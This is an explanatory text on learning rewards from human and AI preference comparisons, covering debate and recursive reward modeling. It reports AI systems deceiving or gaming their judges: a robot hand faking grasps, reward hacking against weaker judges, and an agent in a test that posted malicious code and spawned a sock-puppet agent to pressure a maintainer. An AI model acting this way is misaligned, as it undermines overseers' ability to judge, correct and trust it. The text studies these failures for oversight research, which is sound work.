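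Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in three ways with the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, taught people to calculate one of the two, or reworded the question. They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

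The table gives the results relative to a control group. "Expected outcome" is a third score. It equals the negative of regret when chance plays no part, and otherwise also includes the effects of good and bad luck.

| Intervention | Intended score | People (intervention / control) | Did answers move towards it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
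| Display the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the score | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Teach the score | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
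| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reword it in a game with chance | Expected outcome | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reword it in a game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Displaying the score requires knowing the true reward, which the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Teaching and rewording the question are practical, but the groups were small, and the effects of rewording were weak and hard to control. In the game with chance, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to elicit judgements of expected outcome, but it significantly moved answers towards regret.

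Learning to calculate regret in one game did not bring people's answers closer to regret when they compared clips in another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since these participants reported more difficulty focusing than those who had learned partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because in the new game the untrained control group already matched regret more closely than the group trained on partial return matched partial return. The result suggests that an instruction to judge only what the clip shows, like the one used in 2017, would only partly change how people judge clips.

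People who were taught partial return and answered questions about the same game followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their answers were worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to information that partial returns leave out. A person who looks ahead puts some of that information into the answer, even though the formula doesn't properly account for it.

### Extrapolating from the behaviour on screen

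Assmus and colleagues object that an annotator may not know what the best policy would do, and so cannot judge regret. They propose that people imagine the agent carrying on as it has been. In their formula, a clip of L steps has the score

discounted reward in the clip + γ^(L−1) · Q̂(last step)

where Q̂ is the annotator's estimate of what the same policy will earn from the last step onwards. Suppose an agent reaches a chess position that a grandmaster would win but that this agent usually loses. An annotator who judges by regret values the position highly, while one who extrapolates from the agent's play does not.

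Someone who has just watched hundreds of clips of one agent might plausibly judge a clip by what they expect that agent to do next, but such labels go out of date as the agent changes. An annotator may see little value in reaching a locked door while the agent never manages to open it, and much more once it does. The SP3O algorithm keeps its labels current by collecting new preferences for every batch of policy updates. The 2018 Atari agents kept training on all their labels, including the oldest, until the end.

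In the experiments, a program compared the clips instead of people. It used the reward that the agent went on to earn as Q̂, and answered 50 times for each pair of clips to estimate the probability of each choice. For a 1,000-step robot task with 20-step clips, this works out to about 11 million answers over a training run. The experiments support the algorithm if people judge clips in this way, but they don't provide evidence that people do.

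### Clips that people cannot tell apart

All of these formulas assume that the annotator can see a difference between the clips. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues had people compare pairs of clips of simulated robots on four walking and running tasks. The clips in each pair differed in true reward by 500, 100 or 10. The smaller the difference, the less often people chose the clip with the higher true reward.

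Choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models makes this worse. Mu and colleagues prove, with some approximation, that when all the models' errors are equally large, their predictions differ most for clips of nearly equal value. For example, suppose the models' estimates of the difference in value between two clips typically vary by 1 in either direction. If the true difference is 0, the predicted probability that a person prefers the better clip runs from 0.27 to 0.73. If it is 5, the probability runs only from 0.98 to just under 1. This may be one reason choosing by disagreement did no better than choosing at random in some of the early experiments.

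One remedy is to train the agent on a range of distinct behaviours before any labelling. The program that selects pairs for comparison then favours those with high disagreement and a large difference between the two behaviours' estimated values. The test used a simulated labeller that guesses whenever the scores of two full trajectories differ by less than 30% of the recent average.

| Task | Distinguishable pairs, chosen by disagreement | Distinguishable pairs, chosen by the new method |
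|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% |
| Walker, running | 24% | 46% |
| Quadruped, walking | 36% | 38% |
| Quadruped, running | 25% | 29% |

People also found the new pairs easier to distinguish, but the program still had to guess on more than half of them in every task. Easy pairs produce more accurate labels but less information about fine differences. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiment, the robot failed when the training data lacked the pairs that a person had found too close to rank.

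### Clips that people cannot rank

An annotator may also see the differences between two clips clearly and still be unable to choose, for example when one car is faster, the other is safer, and neither is better overall. This differs from a tie. If two drives were equally good, making one slightly faster would make it the better one, but when speed conflicts with safety, a slight gain in speed still leaves the annotator unable to choose.

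The 2017 program discarded such answers along with those from confused annotators. Recording them as ties would be worse, because the reward model would learn that the extra speed exactly made up for the extra danger, which the annotator never said. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat "incomparable" as a separate answer that carries information. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's advantage in each. The four possible answers have these scores:

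- first is better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- tie: α
- incomparable: γ · |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The constants α, β and γ describe how readily the annotator gives the last two answers. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, an option that is better by 3 on both objectives wins with probability 0.84. If it is better by 3 on one and worse by 3 on the other, the annotator answers "incomparable" with probability 0.94.

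The extra answer makes learning harder. It shows that the objectives conflict, but not which option is faster and which is safer. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss, so training may not find the best solution. This may matter little in practice, since neural network training already has no guarantee of finding it. A larger drawback is that the method learns several rewards instead of one, and someone still has to decide how much speed to give up for safety. The designers also have to know the number of objectives in advance.

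### What the camera does not show

Early in its work with human comparisons, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The annotators saw a flat image from one viewpoint, so they could not judge depth. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to estimate.

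The hand could learn to fake a grasp without any concept of deception. Suppose annotators think that a hand in this position has an 80% chance of holding the object, and a successful grasp has a reward of 1. Real and fake grasps then both get a learned reward of 0.8. If real attempts visibly fail 30% of the time, trying to grasp gets 0.56 on average, while hovering gets 0.8 every time. Online feedback does not correct this, because annotators approve of each new clip for the same reason.

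Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse such failures in general in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that annotators form a belief about what happened from what they see, and choose the clip with the higher expected return under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary reward learning then trains the policy to maximise its apparent return, where on average

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

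The policy that looks best must look at least as good as the policy that is truly best. If it is in fact worse, the formula implies that annotators overestimate it more than the truly best policy, underestimate it less, or both. The researchers call greater overestimation deceptive inflation when the policy gains from it, and they call reduced underestimation overjustification when the policy gives up real reward to make a good impression. The robot hand is an example of deceptive inflation, while a robot that wasted time holding every object up to the camera would be an example of overjustification.

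One example is a software assistant that can hide its error messages. If users take a log without errors as a sign of success, the assistant learns to hide errors instead of avoiding them. In another version, it fills the log with unnecessary detail. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) mentions an experiment in which a simulated overseer could not see whether the agent had reached a diamond or a harmful ghost. The agent learned to approach the ghost.

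A learner that knew what annotators believed could interpret their answers correctly. If annotators approved of the hovering hand because they thought it was holding the object, the learner should reward holding. Lang and colleagues found in small experiments that modelling beliefs this way can improve the policy. But even a perfect model of beliefs is sometimes not enough. If annotators never see the back of an object and always assume it is undamaged, their answers contain no information about how bad damage would be. Lang and colleagues prove that such gaps can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad policies, though in some environments the gaps disappear.

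Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic to write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. They describe a belief as a list of features, such as "the object is in the hand", with a number for how strongly the person thinks each is present. Their preliminary proposal is to adapt large pretrained models to estimate these features. The learner may also have a faulty model of the environment. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses how such a model leads to wrong beliefs about hidden situations, and then to errors in the learned reward.

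### Longer clips, summaries, extra views and "can't tell"

Longer clips show more of the consequences of the agent's behaviour, so annotators have less to guess, but they take longer to watch. They also don't help annotators judge depth, because even an hour of video from the wrong angle hides the gap between hand and object.

Whole episodes also avoid the question of whether people judge by partial return or regret, provided that both episodes start from the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance. The one with the higher partial return then also has the lower regret. Summaries could make whole episodes practical to compare, but they leave things out. A time-lapse with one frame every 10 seconds reduces a 30-minute episode to 180 frames and has only a 20% chance of showing an event that lasts 2 seconds. Written summaries can mention rare events, but if the agent writes them,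 it controls what the annotator sees. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that the money is growing, but they leave such cases out of their analysis.

Extra views are easy to add in a simulator, where a second camera or a display of contact forces needs no new hardware. The white lines worked because the researchers already knew that depth was the problem. An extra view of something else would have added viewing time without showing where the hand really was. Adding a display for every quantity that matters would also bring back some of the work of writing a reward manually.

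The "can't tell" button keeps guesses out of the reward model's training data, which was especially useful to the 2017 contractors in Q\*bert, where short clips were confusing. But it doesn't help when annotators are confident and wrong, as some were about the robot hand. It also leaves the reward model without labels for the situations people find hardest to judge, and the policy may drift into them. Christiano and colleagues asked the Atari contractors to use the button as little as possible. In the pendulum task, the cart could carry the pendulum out of view, so they told contractors to prefer a visible pendulum that had not fallen to one they couldn't see. This discouraged the agent from leaving the screen, but it would also have penalised an agent that balanced the pendulum perfectly off-screen.

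## Judging behaviour better than the judge's own: the recursive reward modeling proposal

A second camera or a longer clip helps an annotator who can't see what happened, but does little for one who sees everything and still can't tell whether the behaviour was good, like a beginner watching a chess master. If people could reward only behaviour at their own level, the method would fail just as agents became most useful. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued that the method can work beyond that level, because for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it.

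### Why a weaker judge might be enough

A person who demonstrates a task or grades single actions needs to know roughly what the best behaviour is, so the agent seldom becomes much better than its teacher. Grading outcomes doesn't require this knowledge, as the backflip showed, because the reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the actions that lead to a good outcome. It can try millions that the judge would never have considered.

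Leike and colleagues concede that judging an output is not always easier than producing it. If the agent outputs only "yes" or "no", judging the answer takes as much work as answering the question, because the output contains nothing to check. They suggest also asking for an explanation, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

They support the assumption with an analogy from computer science, which they credit to Geoffrey Irving and colleagues. NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, though finding one may take extremely long. One example is finding a round trip through a road network that visits every town exactly once. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, but to check a proposed trip, a computer only has to confirm that each town appears once and that the 20 roads exist. Most computer scientists believe that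 some NP problems can't be solved quickly, which would make checking a solution to them easier than finding one. In reward learning, the agent's behaviour corresponds to the proposed solution, and the person evaluates it as the computer checks the trip.

The analogy fails for goals that can't be checked quickly. Leike and colleagues list machine code, corporate networks and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, which has delayed effects. Other goals require something to hold in every possible case. A single security hole shows that a program is insecure, but there is usually no short proof that a program is secure. Similarly, a move in Go is winning if the player has a follow-up to every possible reply, then to every reply after that, and so on to the end of the game, which nobody can check by looking at the board.

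The check on a round trip is also more reliable than a human's evaluation. It is never wrong, however long someone searches for a false trip that passes, whereas people make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit. Evaluation therefore has to be easier than production and also withstand an agent that has trained to pass it.

The Atari results weakly support the optimists. The 2018 agents outplayed the game tester at Pong and Enduro, but their labels came from an oracle, which is a perfect judge. The 2017 Enduro agent is a better example because it learned from human comparisons. In both games, though, success is visible within seconds, when the ball passes the opponent or the car passes another, so the annotators understood what they were watching even if they played worse than the agent.

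### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone) in a place where professionals would hardly have considered it. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. David Silver of DeepMind recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it "broke all of the conventions of Go". According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, wrote on seeing the move that it was beyond his understanding. He later admired it for casting "an invisible net across the board".

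Leike and colleagues give the move as an example of the creativity they want from agents, and exploiting a bug in a simulator as an example of what they don't want. Both kinds of behaviour surprise the judge, who has to tell them apart.

Suppose AlphaGo had learned from comparisons of clips a few moves long, and an annotator had compared a clip of move 37 with a clip of a conventional move from another game. The 2017 rule counts only events in the clip, so if neither clip showed a capture, the annotator would rate them equal and the reward model would learn to value the two moves equally.

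If annotators judge the quality of the decision instead, the result depends on how well they understand Go. Suppose 80% of them think the move is a mistake. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a reward for the clip that is lower by

ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.4

Suppose they also prefer the end of a won game to the end of a lost one 99% of the time, which makes the learned reward for winning about 4.6 higher than for losing. If move 37 raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, the agent gains 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23 in expected reward but loses 1.4 for playing the move, so it learns not to play it. These figures are invented. More labels from the same people would make the penalty more precise but would not remove it.

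Somewhat longer clips might not have helped either. AlphaGo's estimates favoured it from the middle of the game, when professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead.

Comparisons of whole games would have avoided the problem. Lee resigned after move 211, and even someone who doesn't know the rules can see who won. After first imitating human games, AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, with a reward for winning. Move 37 is therefore an argument against judging single moves, but not against judging outcomes, which is what Leike and colleagues propose. The harder cases are tasks whose outcomes are as difficult to judge as that move was.

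Annotators can also approve of a bad move that looks good. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. An annotator who judges positions by territory would prefer the second option, and an agent trained on those judgments would learn to win by more but less often. Unlike the annotators fooled by the simulated hand, this one can see the whole position but judges it by the wrong criterion.

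Expert judges may do better when they have time to study a solution. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), chess grandmasters studied positions together with the moves preferred by AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo. They described some of the moves as "not natural", but also called the ideas clever and hard to spot. This fits the claim that people can appreciate moves they would not have found, though few tasks have such expert judges available.

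### How recursive reward modeling works

For outcomes that people cannot judge unaided, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which agents that people have already trained help them to judge the next one:

1. People train an agent, A₁, by ordinary reward learning on a task whose results they can judge themselves.
2. A₁ helps them judge the results of a harder task. It might summarise a long document, supply background information or solve a part of the problem that the person hands over.
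3. With this help, people give feedback on a second agent, A₂, which trains on a reward model fitted to that feedback.
4. A₂ helps people judge A₃, and the process repeats.

Training all the agents together might work better in practice, because each helper would then train on the kind of work it will have to assess.

The proposal's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. If a novel has 100,000 words and a person reads 250 words a minute, comparing two novels takes more than 13 hours. At that rate, 6,800 comparisons, the number used for an Atari game in 2018, would take about 90,000 hours. In the proposal, helpers summarise the plot and character development, check spelling and grammar, and assess the flow of the prose. If the person reads only a 1,000-word report on each novel, the total falls to about 900 hours. Most educated people could do the helpers' work themselves, so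 they can also judge it.

Each helper's task has to be easier and narrower than the task it helps to judge. If assessing a plot took as much skill as writing the novel, the helper would be as hard to train as the novelist. Together, the helpers also have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks for plagiarism, the novelist may learn to copy. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could list what to check while another looks for omissions.

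The proposal also addresses the gap in the NP analogy. Ordinary reward learning corresponds to statements of the form "there is an x that passes the check". With one helper, the statement becomes

there is an x such that, for every y, the check φ(x, y) succeeds

where x is the agent's proposal and y is, for instance, an objection from the helper. A person can't confirm that a program has no security holes, but can confirm a hole that a helper points out. Each further level adds another "there is" or "for every", which is the form of the statement that a Go move wins. However, this works only if the helper is good enough to find the hole when there is one, and honest enough to report it.

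Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. As a simple illustration, let the error rate in judging agent k be

e_k = b + a · e_(k−1)

where b is the error that arises at each level and a is the factor by which mistakes grow or shrink as they pass on. If b is 2% and a is 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 4%. If a is 1.5, it passes 26% at the fifth level. Several helpers that check each other, or agents that train to find mistakes, might keep a below 1. If the errors stay bounded and each round of reward learning works, one could argue level by level that every agent in the chain does what people want.

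### The five challenges

Leike and colleagues list five obstacles to scaling reward learning, with or without helpers:

1. **Amount of feedback.** People have to supply enough of it at a reasonable cost. Existing material might help. They estimated that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, would cost around $50 million.
2. **Feedback distribution.** The reward model has to be accurate in situations the agent hasn't visited yet, so that it encourages the agent to explore the good ones and avoid the bad ones.
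3. **Reward hacking.** The agent may exploit errors in the reward model, or tamper with the process that produces the reward, such as the human feedback or the computer's memory. They call the exploitation of errors "possibly the greatest weakness" of the approach.
4. **Unacceptable outcomes.** Some mistakes are too costly to make even once, such as a cooking robot's use of a poisonous ingredient.
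5. **Reward-result gap.** An agent with the right reward may still learn the wrong behaviour, for example because it explores too little.

The list has no separate item for the judge's mistakes, even though online feedback, one of the remedies discussed, does not correct them.

### Assisted judgement of text

Early tests of assisted judgement used summaries and code. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a language model to summarise short passages of a book and then summarise the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the whole book. Other experiments gave people criticism written by a language model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models sometimes invented flaws. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they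 were also better critics.

Much of the recent work tests debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, or one criticises the other's answer, and a weaker judge decides. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. At a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

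Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their five human experiments had 507 participants, who were not experts on the questions. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and each question had one true and one false answer. By design, about half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Participants chose an answer, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and chose again.

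Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Groups of participants who combined their answers by weighted voting improved from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate helped, but 57.6% is not far above chance. A label that is right 57.6% of the time, whichever answer is true, carries less than 0.02 bits of information. A label from an annotator who errs 10% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, roughly 30 times as much. An agent could learn from enough of the weaker labels if the mistakes were random, but not if they came from a shared misconception.

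Elasky and colleagues had a weaker AI model judge whether a stronger one had correctly solved programming problems or puzzles with coloured grids. A critic based on the stronger model agreed or disagreed with each solution. The gain in the table is the judge's score when a critic took part minus its score when it was given only the solver's defence. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

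| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone (solver / judge) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 |

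With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3. A wide gap in problem-solving ability was neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule. Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, which matters for training because approving a wrong solution teaches the agent to repeat it.

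Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained a model on a weaker judge's verdicts. The model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was frozen like a reward model. It voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

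Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. This gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak for many more training steps. That matters more, because on a task without known answers nobody can see when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

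This success depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, they grew long and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict it. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions improved but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

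### Assisted judgement of actions

All the experiments in the previous section concern text, including code and written-out puzzles. The evidence about judging sequences of actions is scarcer and less encouraging.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people supervising an agent that uses a web browser. The agent displayed its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. One task in the first study, which had 12 participants, was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan and try again, but 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result.

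The researchers then tried three other ways of presenting the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of the process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. The final design, tested on another 12 people, listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These figures are rough because the groups were small, but an aid that mainly increases confidence in wrong answers would harm a reward model's training data.

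In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on Python tasks with a coding agent and had no help in judging its work. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed a check, and sometimes it contained a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while highly confident, because they ran only general checks or misread the evidence. Training an agent on such approvals would do little to discourage silent defects.

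AI judges have trouble with actions too. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), eleven of them struggled to spot subtle failures in long recordings of computer use.

None of these experiments trained an agent on people's assisted judgements of its actions, as recursive reward modeling would require. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modeling and step-by-step supervision for agents at work. Step-by-step supervision has worked well in mathematics, where people or programs can check each step, but open-ended tasks often have no steps that can be checked this way.

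### Can assisted judgement keep pace?

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, doubts that human feedback will be enough. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, regard training on human feedback as a temporary fix. In Field's paraphrase, such training rewards AI systems for getting a high score, which is different from teaching them to help people.

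Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task. When the code's maintainer stood in its way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and supported the request. The maintainer was not labelling training data, but the case shows an agent influencing a human judge instead of meeting the judge's standard. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) also reports Christiano's observation that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator wants. Such a system could mislead a judge who would assess its ordinary behaviour accurately.

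Others are more hopeful. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely to work for stronger models than updating the reward model online, because the critic improves along with the solver. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, plans to train an assistant to answer questions about another model's behaviour, such as whether it is reward hacking. In an August 2026 debate, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that current institutions are more or less incapable of aligning superhuman AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to gustaf's transcript (2026, *Transcript*).

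The two sides disagree less about the near future. Summarising his interview with Christiano in *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) writes that better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. Kenton and colleagues' result covers a judge only moderately weaker than the model it trained. Whether critics will keep up over larger gaps is an empirical question, and the decline Engels and colleagues measured is a reason for doubt. There is also little practical experience, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

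## Vision-language models as judges of clips

A vision-language model can do all the judging, rather than just help a person judge. A program gives the model a description of the goal and two images or clips, then asks which is closer to the goal. The answers train a reward model in the usual way. A person only has to write down the goal, which may take one sentence.

### RL-VLM-F

Many early attempts to get rewards from such models skipped the comparisons. They used networks such as CLIP, which converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. If g is the list for the goal and x is the list for the current image, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

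reward = (g · x) / (|g| · |x|)

*Preference VLM* (2025) plots this reward over an expert's attempt at a task and finds that it only partly tracks progress, so it is too coarse for tasks that involve handling objects.

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) returned to comparisons. During training, the program drew random pairs of images from the agent's experience and sent each pair to a vision-language model in two requests. The first asked the model to describe each image and say whether the two differed in how well they achieved the goal. The second repeated the model's written analysis and asked for a single number: 0 if the first image was better, 1 if the second was, and −1 if there was no difference or the analysis was inconclusive. The program discarded the pairs marked −1 and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the remaining pairs. The rest of the training followed PEBBLE,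 including recalculating old rewards. Asking for the answer in one step worked less well on three of four tasks.

Each "clip" was a single image, so there was no need to work out which step of a clip decided the answer. But a still image can't show whether a tilted pole is falling or swinging back up. Wang and colleagues restricted the method to tasks whose success is visible in the images.

The researchers tested the method on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it. Google's Gemini Pro labelled six of them. It did badly on the cloth, so OpenAI's GPT-4V labelled that one. On every task except folding the cloth, the agents did at least as well as agents trained on perfect labels from the true reward.

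In the sweeping task, the vision-language model's labels led to better results than labels that perfectly matched the benchmark's own reward. That reward included a bonus for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for sweeping it into a hole. The written goal mentioned only the distance between the cube and the hole.

Asking the same model for a score between 0 and 1 worked less well on every task. On the drawer task, most scores were probably 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. A comparison can still separate two poor attempts that would both score 0.

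Wang and colleagues checked the labels against the true reward and sorted the pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in task progress. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task. Like people, the model was generally less accurate when the images were more similar.

The researchers also made the clips easier to judge. In the three robot-arm tasks, they made the arm transparent, moved the camera to put the object near the centre of the picture, and started the gripper close to the object. These changes are possible in a simulator, but with a real camera, software would have to remove the arm from the picture. The results therefore show that a 2024 model could supply good enough labels when the view was arranged to make judging easier.

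### One reward model for many robots

RL-VLM-F fits a new reward model to every task. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) uses a later version to label image pairs from stored recordings, but this version also learns a separate reward for each goal. Other researchers have trained vision-language models to output rewards directly, so that one network can score tasks and robots that were not in its training data.

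The main obstacle is a shortage of recorded failures. Most large collections of robot recordings consist of successful demonstrations, and a reward model trained only on successes has no examples of behaviour that should score low. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures by pairing videos of successes with different instructions. For example, a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial failure if the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, and a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short, before the task was finished. Other data came from RoboArena, where people had scored real robot attempts, many of them unsuccessful.

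Their training set has 45,072 examples, each scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). They used it to adapt the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error on test videos rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, brought comparisons back on a much larger scale. Their dataset has over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The program builds comparisons from it without new human labels:

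- It prefers a successful attempt to a failed one at the same task, or the attempt with the higher progress score where people had given scores.
- It prefers a video that matches the instruction to a video of a different task.
- It prefers a video played forwards to the same video with a stretch played backwards, which looks like a robot undoing its work.

The network, also based on Qwen3-VL, learns to predict these preferences and to estimate progress at each frame. In an expert demonstration, the target for progress is the fraction of the video that has passed, so it is 0.75 three quarters of the way through. Agents train on the progress estimate, which the comparisons affect only indirectly, through the network that makes both predictions.

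Comparisons still made a large difference. Liang and colleagues had the model rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts by the progress it estimated at the end of each, in places and camera set-ups outside the training data. The score, which was the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.31 with progress training alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when the comparisons included real failures. It was only 0.33 with a Bradley-Terry loss, which scores each video separately. The comparisons apparently helped because the network could examine both videos together.

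### How often the judges are right

Given two attempts of different quality, Robometer picked the better one 82.5% of the time, averaged over six sets of recordings. GPT-5 mini, prompted in the style of RL-VLM-F with the last frame of each video, was right 55.5% of the time. Its prompt also allowed the answer "no difference", which was never correct here, so its score can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing between two videos. When the two videos showed different tasks and the model had to pick the one that matched the instruction, Robometer was right 97.6% of the time and GPT-5 mini 65.1%. These tests measure agreement with the quality labels that the researchers gave their own recordings.

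Lee and colleagues compared 22 models on 2,831 videos whose scores a person had checked. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.69, Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, by 0.91. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage, because it was also used to help create and check the artificial failures, and the human checkers saw its reasoning next to each score. The checkers also discarded videos whose scores they disagreed with, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

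Both teams then trained real robots with the judges, using reinforcement learning to steer a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts. The first two tasks used the larger RoboReward model, and the last two used the smaller one.

| Task | Before training | Human rewards | Robometer | RoboReward | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
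| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 75% | not tested | 50% | 10% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 90% | not tested | 80% | 45% |
| Move a bowl from a dish rack to the table | 20% | not tested | 85% | 55% | not tested |
| Put corn in a pot, then put on the lid | 20% | not tested | 70% | 20% | not tested |

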